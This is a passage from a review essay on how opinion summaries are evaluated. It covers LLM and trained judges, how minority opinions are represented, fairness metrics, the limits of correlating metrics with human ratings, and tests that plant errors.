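In the DeliberationBank study, researchers gave LLM judges the same material as the annotators, along with each annotator's written opinion. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.4 with people's. The judges did best on representativeness and policy approval, with correlations of about 0.30 to 0.35, and very small models did badly on everything. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-5's Pearson correlation for representativeness to 0.42, but its correlation for informativeness was only 0.12.

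It is unfair to compare these figures with the much higher 0.70 that GPT-3.5 judges reached for faithfulness on Amazon summaries. The Amazon judges had to predict the average of three experts' scores, while these had to predict a single rating by one member of the public. If the ratings of two people with the same opinion had a correlation of 0.5, a judge that perfectly predicted the average rating of such people would have a correlation of only 0.71 with any one person's ratings. An observed correlation of 0.40 would then correspond to 0.57 with the average. The actual maximum is unknown because each combination of an opinion and a summary has only one rating.

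Fish and colleagues predicted individual ratings much more successfully. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was nearly as accurate (83.3%) when the two ratings came from different people judging the same statement, so it wasn't just recognising popular statements.

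GPT-4o had more information about each participant, though. Participants had spent a median of 26 minutes on their answers, and the prompt included their ratings of four other statements, with their reasons. The task was probably easier too, because it is much easier to predict how an opponent of abortion will rate a statement in favour of it than how they will rate a summary that reports both sides.

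### A small judge trained on the ratings

The DeliberationBank researchers also trained their own judge, DeliberationJudge. It uses DeBERTa, a small language model related to BERT. DeliberationJudge joins the question, one person's opinion and the summary into a single text, which DeBERTa turns into a vector. A final layer converts the vector into four scores between 0 and 1, one for each dimension.

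The researchers trained the model on 3,600 of the 4,500 annotations to bring its scores closer to people's. They put the comparisons between summaries on a scale from −1 to 7, to leave room for summaries better than a 5 or worse than a 1, and then rescaled everything to run from 0 to 1. A rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75, so a difference of 0.08 in the model's scores equals 0.64 points on the original five-point scale.

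They also chose an error formula that normally limits the influence of extreme ratings. It has no such effect with their settings, because it only limits the influence of errors greater than 1, and no error on this scale can be that large.

The paper reports an overall correlation of about 0.48 with people on the remaining 900 annotations, but the separate figures for the four dimensions average 0.45. The table gives these as Spearman correlations.

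| Judge | Representativeness | Informativeness | Neutrality | Policy approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with five examples | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on the same ratings | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| DeliberationJudge | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| DeliberationJudge on two new questions | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

DeliberationJudge is clearly the best of these on the original ten questions. It also takes only about 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most of the LLM judges took more than eight seconds. Speed matters when a summary of 1,000 comments needs 1,000 judgements, one for each person.

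For the last row, the researchers collected new opinions and ratings on mobile phones in schools and on flexible working. The judge's correlations fell by 0.15 to 0.39 on these topics, so much of what it had learned evidently applied only to the original questions.

The results on the original questions may also overstate the judge's accuracy. Each summary had six annotators, and the researchers split the annotations at random, so the judge had already been trained on other people's ratings of almost every summary in the test. It might predict a new person's rating fairly well from those ratings alone, without making much use of the person's opinion. Keeping whole summaries, or whole questions, out of the training data would give a stricter test.

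The judge also ranked the five models that wrote the summaries. Its ranking for representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with people's. With only five models, a random ranking would correlate at least that well more than one time in six.

### Two ways to be in a minority

The researchers used DeliberationJudge to test whether summaries neglect minority opinions. They collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the US, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. Language models summarised each set, and the judge scored each summary against every opinion in its set.

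The researchers defined a minority in two ways. First, they counted participants who said they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Second, they used a program to turn each opinion into a vector and find opinions unusually far from their nearest neighbours. For tariffs, they searched separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided, and picked the most unusual 10% of each group. For AI, they searched within eight groups of opinions on similar topics.

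Minority opinions generally scored lower for representativeness under both definitions. For people who considered themselves a minority, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For the opinions the program picked out, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Groups of the same size chosen at random differed from the rest by only 0.001 or 0.002, so chance can't explain the gaps.

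The two definitions of a minority, feeling out of step with the country and writing something unusual, cover almost entirely different people. Of everyone in at least one of the two minorities, only 9% for tariffs and 10% for AI were in both. The published figures imply that each group included roughly 110 of the 1,000 people in the tariff survey, and that about 18 people belonged to both. Two unrelated groups of that size would share about 12 people, so the two traits are only very weakly related.

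One person who claimed to hold a minority view wrote that more data was needed to tell whether tariffs would help, but many others had written the same. The program picked out one person who welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race and another who used AI to help ferment kombucha, though neither thought their opinion was unusual.

Neither definition captures what most people would mean by a political minority, which is the smaller side in a disagreement. If 15% of participants supported the tariffs for the usual economic reasons, the program would treat most of them as typical because it compares supporters only with one another. The researchers had recorded which side each participant took, so they could have compared the scores of the larger and smaller sides directly.

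Some omissions are reasonable. A summary of 1,000 comments on AI can't be expected to mention kombucha, and it would score higher on a metric based on prevalence if it left kombucha out. But neither the judge's scores nor the metrics for reviews show whether an omitted comment was trivial or important.

The main reason for caution is that these gaps are in the trained judge's ratings, not people's. Averaging over 1,000 opinions doesn't remove the judge's systematic errors. It did much worse on unfamiliar questions, so it may also be unreliable on unfamiliar opinions, which are what the program looks for. It may also have learned that people who express doubt give low ratings regardless of the summary. Doubt is common among people who see themselves as a minority, so that association alone could produce a gap.

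As a partial check that needs no new data, the researchers could run their program on the opinions of the 4,500 annotators and see whether people with unusual opinions did give lower ratings.

### Majority and minority opinions in tweets

Bilal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Template-based Abstractive Microblog Opinion Summarisation*, made minority opinions part of the required summary format. Three journalists summarised groups of 20 to 50 tweets about COVID-19 or UK elections. Each summary gives the main story, then the majority opinion if there is one, then any minority opinions. For example, most users in one group thought it was lovely that the singer Miley Cyrus had a homeless man accept her award, while a minority called it a publicity stunt.

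The journalists agreed least on minority opinions. When all three summarised the same 100 groups, the average ROUGE-1 score between their summaries was 35 out of 100 for the main story, 28 for the majority opinion and 23 for minority opinions. ROUGE is a crude measure of agreement, but a neural metric gave the same order.

Four experts then checked whether summaries of 100 groups of tweets contained a majority opinion and a minority opinion.

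| Summaries by | Contain a majority opinion | Contain a minority opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 86% | 64% |
| SummPip, which merges similar sentences | 32% | 36% |
| LexRank, which copies tweets | 15% | 62% |
| BART, without training on these summaries | 8% | 60% |

LexRank and BART seem to report minority opinions almost as often as the journalists do, but the experts recorded only whether a minority opinion was present, not whether it was correct. One sentence expressing a minority view was enough, as was a phrase such as "a few users", so a system that copies a few assorted tweets will often meet the criterion by chance. A majority opinion had to fill most of the summary or come with a phrase such as "most users think".

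A second evaluation did consider correctness. Three experts used best-worst scaling to compare three versions of BART by how well the opinions in their summaries matched those in the journalists' summary. The original version scored −0.54, a version trained on 10% of the collection scored 0.14, and one trained on 70% scored 0.40. Training clearly helped, but this test measures agreement with the journalists' summaries, which are least reliable on minority opinions.

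Bilal and colleagues also examined 30 summaries by the trained versions. Eight contained invented or distorted opinions, and 12 left out important information. According to one summary, the majority were "pleased" that the US led the world in coronavirus cases and deaths. Another left out the accusation that Miley Cyrus had staged a publicity stunt. Most of the tweets making that accusation fell beyond BART's input limit, so the model never received them. Newer models accept far longer inputs, which should make this error much rarer.

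### Measuring balance without asking each person

Other researchers check whether a summary keeps the proportions of its sources, as *REFER* does with praise and criticism in reviews. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) applies this check to left-leaning and right-leaning tweets, using a trained classifier to label each sentence of the summary.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, used BARTScore to estimate how much of each summary reflected each group. To check the metric, annotators calculated the same shares by splitting each summary into small claims and tracing them to their sources. The BARTScore estimates and the annotators' shares had a correlation of about 0.91.

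The 0.91 is impressive, but it comes from GPT-3.5's summaries of tweets about an allergy drug, where the groups were men and women. The researchers had also chosen one of the metric's settings because it brought the scores closest to the annotators' shares. They also applied the metric to public debates, but this result doesn't show that it works there. When annotators rated the overall fairness of the debate summaries, all four models received the worst possible result, so these ratings can't show whether a metric ranks the models correctly.

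Readers may not care what share of a summary comes from each group. In *Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021), six annotators judged summaries made of 15 tweets, which the researchers had selected to favour one group or the other to varying degrees. For tweets about the 2016 US election, the annotators usually called a summary fair when it had similar numbers of pro-Republican and pro-Democratic tweets. For tweets about the MeToo movement, the balance between male and female authors made no consistent difference. The annotators didn't know who had written the tweets, and they judged fairness mainly by whether the summary covered the range of opinions.

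ROUGE-1 scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 with the share of annotators who called a summary very fair. A summary with 12 pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones scored about the same as one with six of each. Shandilya and colleagues did better with a measure of how unequally a summary covers the different opinions, which correlated at 0.74 to 0.94 with the share who called it very unfair. However, the same six people judged both coverage and fairness, and each correlation is based on only six to eight summaries. With so few summaries, neither the ROUGE correlations nor the 0.74 differ significantly from zero.

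A summary of a parliamentary debate must also attribute each position to the right speaker. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, illustrate the problem with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. They use a language model to extract what the summary says about each speaker, then compare each extract with that speaker's original words using BERTScore and average the results.

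| Summary | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Scoring each speaker separately puts the four summaries in a sensible order, though the paraphrase still scores much closer to the two bad summaries than to the faithful one. Cunningham and colleagues then applied the method to 50 debates from the European Parliament. Most of the five models they tested represented speakers in the middle of a debate less well than those at the start. Telling the models to give everyone equal attention didn't help, but summarising each speech separately before combining the results did.

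Three experts checked the extraction step for 30 speakers and found it 96% accurate. That check doesn't cover the comparison with the original speech. BERTScore has difficulty with opposites, so it could still give a high score to a summary that reverses a speaker's position. To test the whole method, the researchers would need people to read the speeches and judge how well the summaries represent each speaker.

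## What a correlation with human ratings leaves out

The case for most automatic metrics rests on their correlation with human ratings. That correlation can be high because the test included a few terrible systems, or because the metric relies on a shortcut that happens to work on the test summaries. Poor references, or chance in a small sample, can also make it low.

### Close contests are harder

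A researcher with a new system usually wants to know whether it is slightly better than last year's. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers on news summaries and found that the average reported improvement was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points out of 100. The usual system-level correlation also counts pairs of systems that are 5 or 10 points apart, which are much easier to rank correctly.

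They therefore computed Kendall's tau only on the pairs whose automatic scores differed by less than a chosen amount. They did this for the 16 systems in SummEval and the 25 in REALSumm, another collection of human judgements of news summaries.

| Pairs of systems | ROUGE-1's tau, SummEval | ROUGE-1's tau, REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pairs less than 0.5 points apart | 0.08 | 0.00 |

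About a fifth of SummEval's 120 pairs are this close. A tau of 0.08 over 24 pairs means that 13 are in the right order and 11 are in the wrong order. BERTScore did better, but its tau still fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the closest fifth of pairs.

Any imperfect metric will do worse when two scores are nearly equal, so some drop is inevitable. Deutsch and colleagues also acknowledge that they had few close pairs, and that the human ratings may be too imprecise to show which of two similar systems is better, in which case even a perfect metric would get a low tau. They defend ROUGE by arguing that steady gains over several years probably reflect real progress, even if many of the half-point gains along the way do not.

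The Yelp averages that Shen and Wan published allow the same check. BARTScore's tau with sentiment consistency is 0.77 over all 91 pairs of systems. On the 18 pairs with the closest BARTScores, it orders 13 as people did and 5 the other way, for a tau of 0.44. But three of those five mistakes are among MeanSum, RecurSum and Opinosis, the systems that people rated lowest, and nobody would need to choose between those. Among the seven systems that people rated highest, BARTScore orders 18 of the 20 untied pairs as people did, so the bad systems don't explain its success on Yelp.

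### Good summaries tend to be good at everything

A metric can correlate with human ratings of one quality while measuring another. In OpinSummEval, annotators needed the reviews to judge sentiment consistency, but they could judge readability and self-coherence (whether a summary contradicts itself) from the summary alone. Across the 14 systems, sentiment consistency ratings have a tau of 0.63 with readability ratings and 0.84 with self-coherence ratings. None of the 26 metrics has a tau above 0.77 with sentiment consistency. A program that perfectly predicted the self-coherence ratings would therefore rank systems on sentiment consistency better than any of these metrics, without using the reviews.

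A partial correlation removes some of this overlap. If x is the metric, y the sentiment ratings and z the self-coherence ratings, it is

τ(x, y given z) = (τxy − τxz τyz) ÷ √((1 − τxz²)(1 − τyz²))

BARTScore's tau falls from 0.77 to 0.37, and ChatGPT's tau with the handwritten prompt falls from 0.56 to 0.09. These figures are rough because there are so few systems. The correction may also go too far, since part of the overlap is real: a summary that contradicts itself about the food has probably also misreported what customers thought of it.

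*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, gives another reason not to read too much into correlations between scores for different traits. Able writers tend to do well on several traits, so a rater's scores for those traits will be correlated even if the rater judges each one separately. The study estimated how much correlation remained after allowing for the quality of the essays. By this measure, human raters let one impression influence several scores at least as much as LLM judges did. On one set of essays, the median for LLM judges was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

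Copying is the most damaging shortcut for faithfulness. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared two trained metrics, FactCC and DAE, with density, a simple measure of the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its source. It used human faithfulness ratings of 16 news summarisers. The last column covers only systems that people rated above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness and that copied relatively little.

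| Metric | Pairs in the right order, all systems | Pairs in the right order, faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| New metric trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Over all systems, the three trained metrics do no better than measuring how much a system copies. Among the faithful systems that copy little, which are most like today's language models, all three do worse than chance. DAE's scores for single summaries correlated at 0.76 with density, a measure of copying, but only at 0.38 with the human ratings.

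Durmus and colleagues trained their own metric, shown in the last row, to predict faithfulness while penalising it for retaining any information about density. Its accuracy of 59% is still poor, but it is evidence that part of the problem lies in what the older metrics learned.

Shortcuts can also predict the labels in pairwise comparisons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple programs on surface features of the texts and tested them on five public collections used to validate LLM judges. The programs reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. An LLM judge could therefore agree with some of these labels without assessing what they are supposed to measure.

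A metric that measures only coherence will still pick the right system if good systems are good at everything, but it fails when a system writes well and invents things. MultimodalSum, one of the older systems in SummEval-OP, averaged 4.62 for fluency and 2.27 for faithfulness.

### What 14 systems can show

If a metric has no relationship with the human ratings, the standard error of tau for n systems is

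√(2(2n + 5) ÷ (9n(n − 1)))

With 14 systems, the standard error of Kendall's tau is 0.20 when there is no true correlation, so the cut-off for significance in OpinSummEval is about 0.40. A metric whose true tau is 0.40 would reach significance about half the time, and one whose true tau is 0.30 about three times in ten, so a test of this size will miss many moderately useful metrics.

The significance cut-off also exaggerates small differences. In Shen and Wan's results, a tau of 0.40 counts as significant and 0.38 does not. With 91 pairs of systems, ordering one more pair correctly raises tau by 0.02, which can be enough to make a correlation significant.

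The uncertainty is just as large for the better metrics. BLANC has a tau of 0.62 with sentiment consistency, with a rough 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.87, which includes BARTScore's 0.77. This interval treats the 14 systems as a random sample of all possible systems. The comparison is somewhat more precise because both metrics scored the same summaries, but the data still aren't enough to establish which is better.

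Shen and Wan's table contains 148 system-level correlations, counting every version of every metric. If no metric worked, about seven would be significant by chance, whereas 42 are. The overall pattern is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but an isolated result might be, such as the correlation of 0.44 between the recall version of BERTScore and readability.

News collections include more systems, but their correlations are not much more certain. Deutsch and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2's correlation on SummEval, so the metric could be anything from useless to excellent. The intervals are wide partly because researchers usually compute both the automatic and the human averages on only the 100 articles that people rated. A program can score summaries of all 11,490 test articles, and doing so narrowed the intervals by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on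 REALSumm.

The same remedy would work for reviews, because Yelp has far more than 100 businesses and a metric that needs no reference can score summaries of any of them. But the human averages would remain uncertain. In Deutsch and colleagues' simulations, two rankings based on human ratings of different random sets of articles agreed with a tau of only about 0.80 to 0.85. They recommend putting the effort into direct human comparisons between similar systems.

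### Eight reviews and 1,500 reviews

The Yelp and Amazon collections both use eight reviews per item, which Siledar and colleagues call a major limitation of the field. Eight Amazon reviews contain about 460 tokens, while the hotels in *OpinioRAG* have about 1,500 reviews each, or 207,000 tokens. The newest summariser in Siledar and colleagues' study is a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, and the newest in OpinSummEval is a GPT-3.5 model.

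A metric that correlates well with human ratings on eight reviews may not do so on 1,500. Suppose an entailment classifier wrongly finds support for an invented statement in 1% of reviews, and the metric accepts a statement if any review supports it. The metric would accept the invention about 8% of the time with eight reviews and almost always with 1,500, even though the classifier is equally accurate in both cases.

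A change of subject can also weaken a metric's correlation with human ratings. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, found that most tests of metrics use news articles. They cite a study in which entailment and question-answering metrics had correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 with human ratings on news, but −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical texts. When Schmidtová and colleagues used LLM judges outside news, to find errors in hotel highlights, some models marked too many and others too few.

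Collecting new ratings on large sets of reviews is impractical. A set of 207,000 tokens is roughly 150,000 words, which would take a person about ten hours to read, and no rater will do that for each hotel.

### Human writers against the models of 2026

Human writing may still be a useful standard, even though people rated the human summaries in the Amazon collection as less faithful than those of every large language model. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, from June 2026, reports the opposite for five leading models of that spring, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The summaries covered Chinese web novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles, videos of research talks, and EU laws in 24 languages.

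For each of 1,820 sources, three raters saw the source with six unlabelled summaries, one by a person and five by models. They scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, then ranked all six. The raters placed the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. When the models served as judges, without scoring their own summaries, they rated the human summary higher in 70% to 95% of cases.

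Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. One badly chosen prompt is unlikely to explain the human lead, because human summaries still scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness when the researchers shortened the prompt, raised the models' randomness or had the models correct their own drafts.

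The quality of the references is a better explanation for why the two studies disagree than the age of the models. The 2026 study used texts such as editors' plot synopses and the EU's official summaries of its laws, whereas the writers in the Amazon study had to imitate a customer. Model age can't explain the disagreement because the Amazon study used much older models, which should have been easier for people to beat.

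A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. The models might have seen the published references during training, so the 2026 researchers had 81 crowdworkers write 120 new summaries. The writers followed the same instructions as the models, had up to two hours for each summary, and could not use AI. The human summaries' lead over the models' on informativeness and faithfulness grew in all five collections. Crowdworkers can evidently write better summaries than the models if they have enough time and sensible instructions, though the experiment included only 24 new summaries per collection.

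The raters also differed. Three students who knew the field rated the Amazon summaries and discussed their disagreements. The 2026 study kept 167 of 787 crowdworkers, those whose scores on 20 practice items correlated at 0.65 or more with an expert's on every quality. It later excluded anyone whose scores differed too much from the other raters'. These rules remove careful people who disagree with the expert along with careless ones, and each collection had only one expert. I also doubt many raters read the web novels in full.

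Finally, the task may favour people more in some domains than in others. Summarising a novel requires deciding what matters over a long story, whereas a model summarising eight short reviews can include nearly everything. The 2026 study contains no reviews, so it doesn't show that people would beat current models at summarising them. Researchers could test this by commissioning third-person summaries of the reviews of the 32 Amazon products and having both kinds of raters compare them with summaries by current models.

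### Planting errors

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating the errors themselves. They take a good summary, change one thing and check whether the score falls. Because they know what they changed, they don't depend on raters, who sometimes overlook mistakes. For example, Zhang and colleagues found a sentence that people had labelled faithful although it turned a pending proposal into a settled fact. Tay and colleagues used an early version of this method for opinions, in a test that swapped sentiment words.

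*GO FIGURE* (2020) set out five conditions that a metric of factual accuracy should meet. One is sensitivity, meaning that the score should fall as researchers insert more errors. The paper measured sensitivity as the correlation between the level of error and the score, and repeated the test for different subjects and kinds of error.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) similarly uses errors of increasing severity to separate metrics that only detect errors from those that also rank them by severity. For example, suppose a metric gives a hotel summary 0.9 when it is correct, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 when it has one, two and three errors. The metric detects the errors, since every flawed summary scores below the correct one, but it ranks the summary with three errors above the one with a single error.

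A complete test also needs harmless edits, because a metric that lowers its score after every edit would detect every planted error. Such a test might look like this for the summary "The rooms were clean. It was noisy at night."

| Change | Faithfulness score should |
|---|---|
| "clean" becomes "dirty" | Fall |
| Add "The pool is lovely." | Fall |
| "It was noisy at night" becomes "Every guest complained of noise at night" | Fall |
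| "noisy" becomes "loud" | Stay the same |
| Add "The reviews discuss the hotel." | Stay the same |

The last change would probably raise a summary's scores on several metrics, even though it looks trivial. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added "the document discusses" and similar filler to summaries. This raised the scores of SummaC, MiniCheck and two other trained metrics by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did. In an example they chose for its effect, adding a claim that the summary was faithful raised the score of a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release from 0.33 to 0.76 on the AlignScore metric.

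GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, was the most reliable of the six metrics the researchers tested. It consistently scored corrected summaries higher, and filler or rewording hardly changed its scores. But it sometimes relied on its training instead of the source. When the researchers altered the source to contradict a well-known fact, the judge scored the true but unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases. When the source was accurate, it scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases. An LLM judging summaries of hotel reviews could make the same mistake if its training associated a famous hotel with luxury but the guests described it as shabby.

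Chen and colleagues report two rates for each judge:

- invariance = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same
- sensitivity = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

A judge that always gives a 5 has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. One that changes its verdict after every edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both average 0.5, so a single combined score would hide their opposite faults. In one test, seven LLM judges decided whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and people determined which edits changed the right answer. At comparable settings, the judges averaged 0.945 on invariance but only 0.319 on sensitivity.

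The LLM judges noticed more often when a claim was broadened than when it was made more emphatic. Both kinds of exaggeration occur in opinion summaries, where "some guests" can become "guests" and "a little noisy" can become "unbearably noisy". Nobody has shown that the result carries over to reviews, but if it does, LLM judges would be more likely to miss added emphasis than a broadened claim.

Planted errors can also show whether a judge confuses one quality with another. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at a particular quality. For example, adding spelling mistakes should lower a summary's fluency score but not its faithfulness score. They found that LLM judges do confuse qualities. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) calls this a lack of discriminant validity, meaning that scores for supposedly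 different qualities partly measure the same thing. Correlations alone can't show whether a judge confuses fluency with faithfulness, because a good summary may deserve high scores for both.

Planted errors may be easier to detect than real ones, which is the main objection to using them. A program that replaces "clean" with "dirty" makes a more obvious mistake than a model that presents one complaint as a trend. Ramprasad and Wallace reduced this problem by using real errors that language models had made in summaries and people had corrected with as few changes as possible. Their harmless edits came from GPT-4, which may occasionally have introduced errors.

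Researchers could also test a metric by keeping an opinion summary fixed and changing the reviews. If six guests call the rooms clean and one calls them dirty, "The rooms were clean" should score well. If the numbers are reversed, a metric that accounts for how many guests share an opinion should give the summary a lower score. SummaC's simpler version would give the same score both times, because one supporting review is enough for a high score. The test would work equally well with 1,500 reviews, because a program can control how many guests hold each view, so nobody has to read them all.
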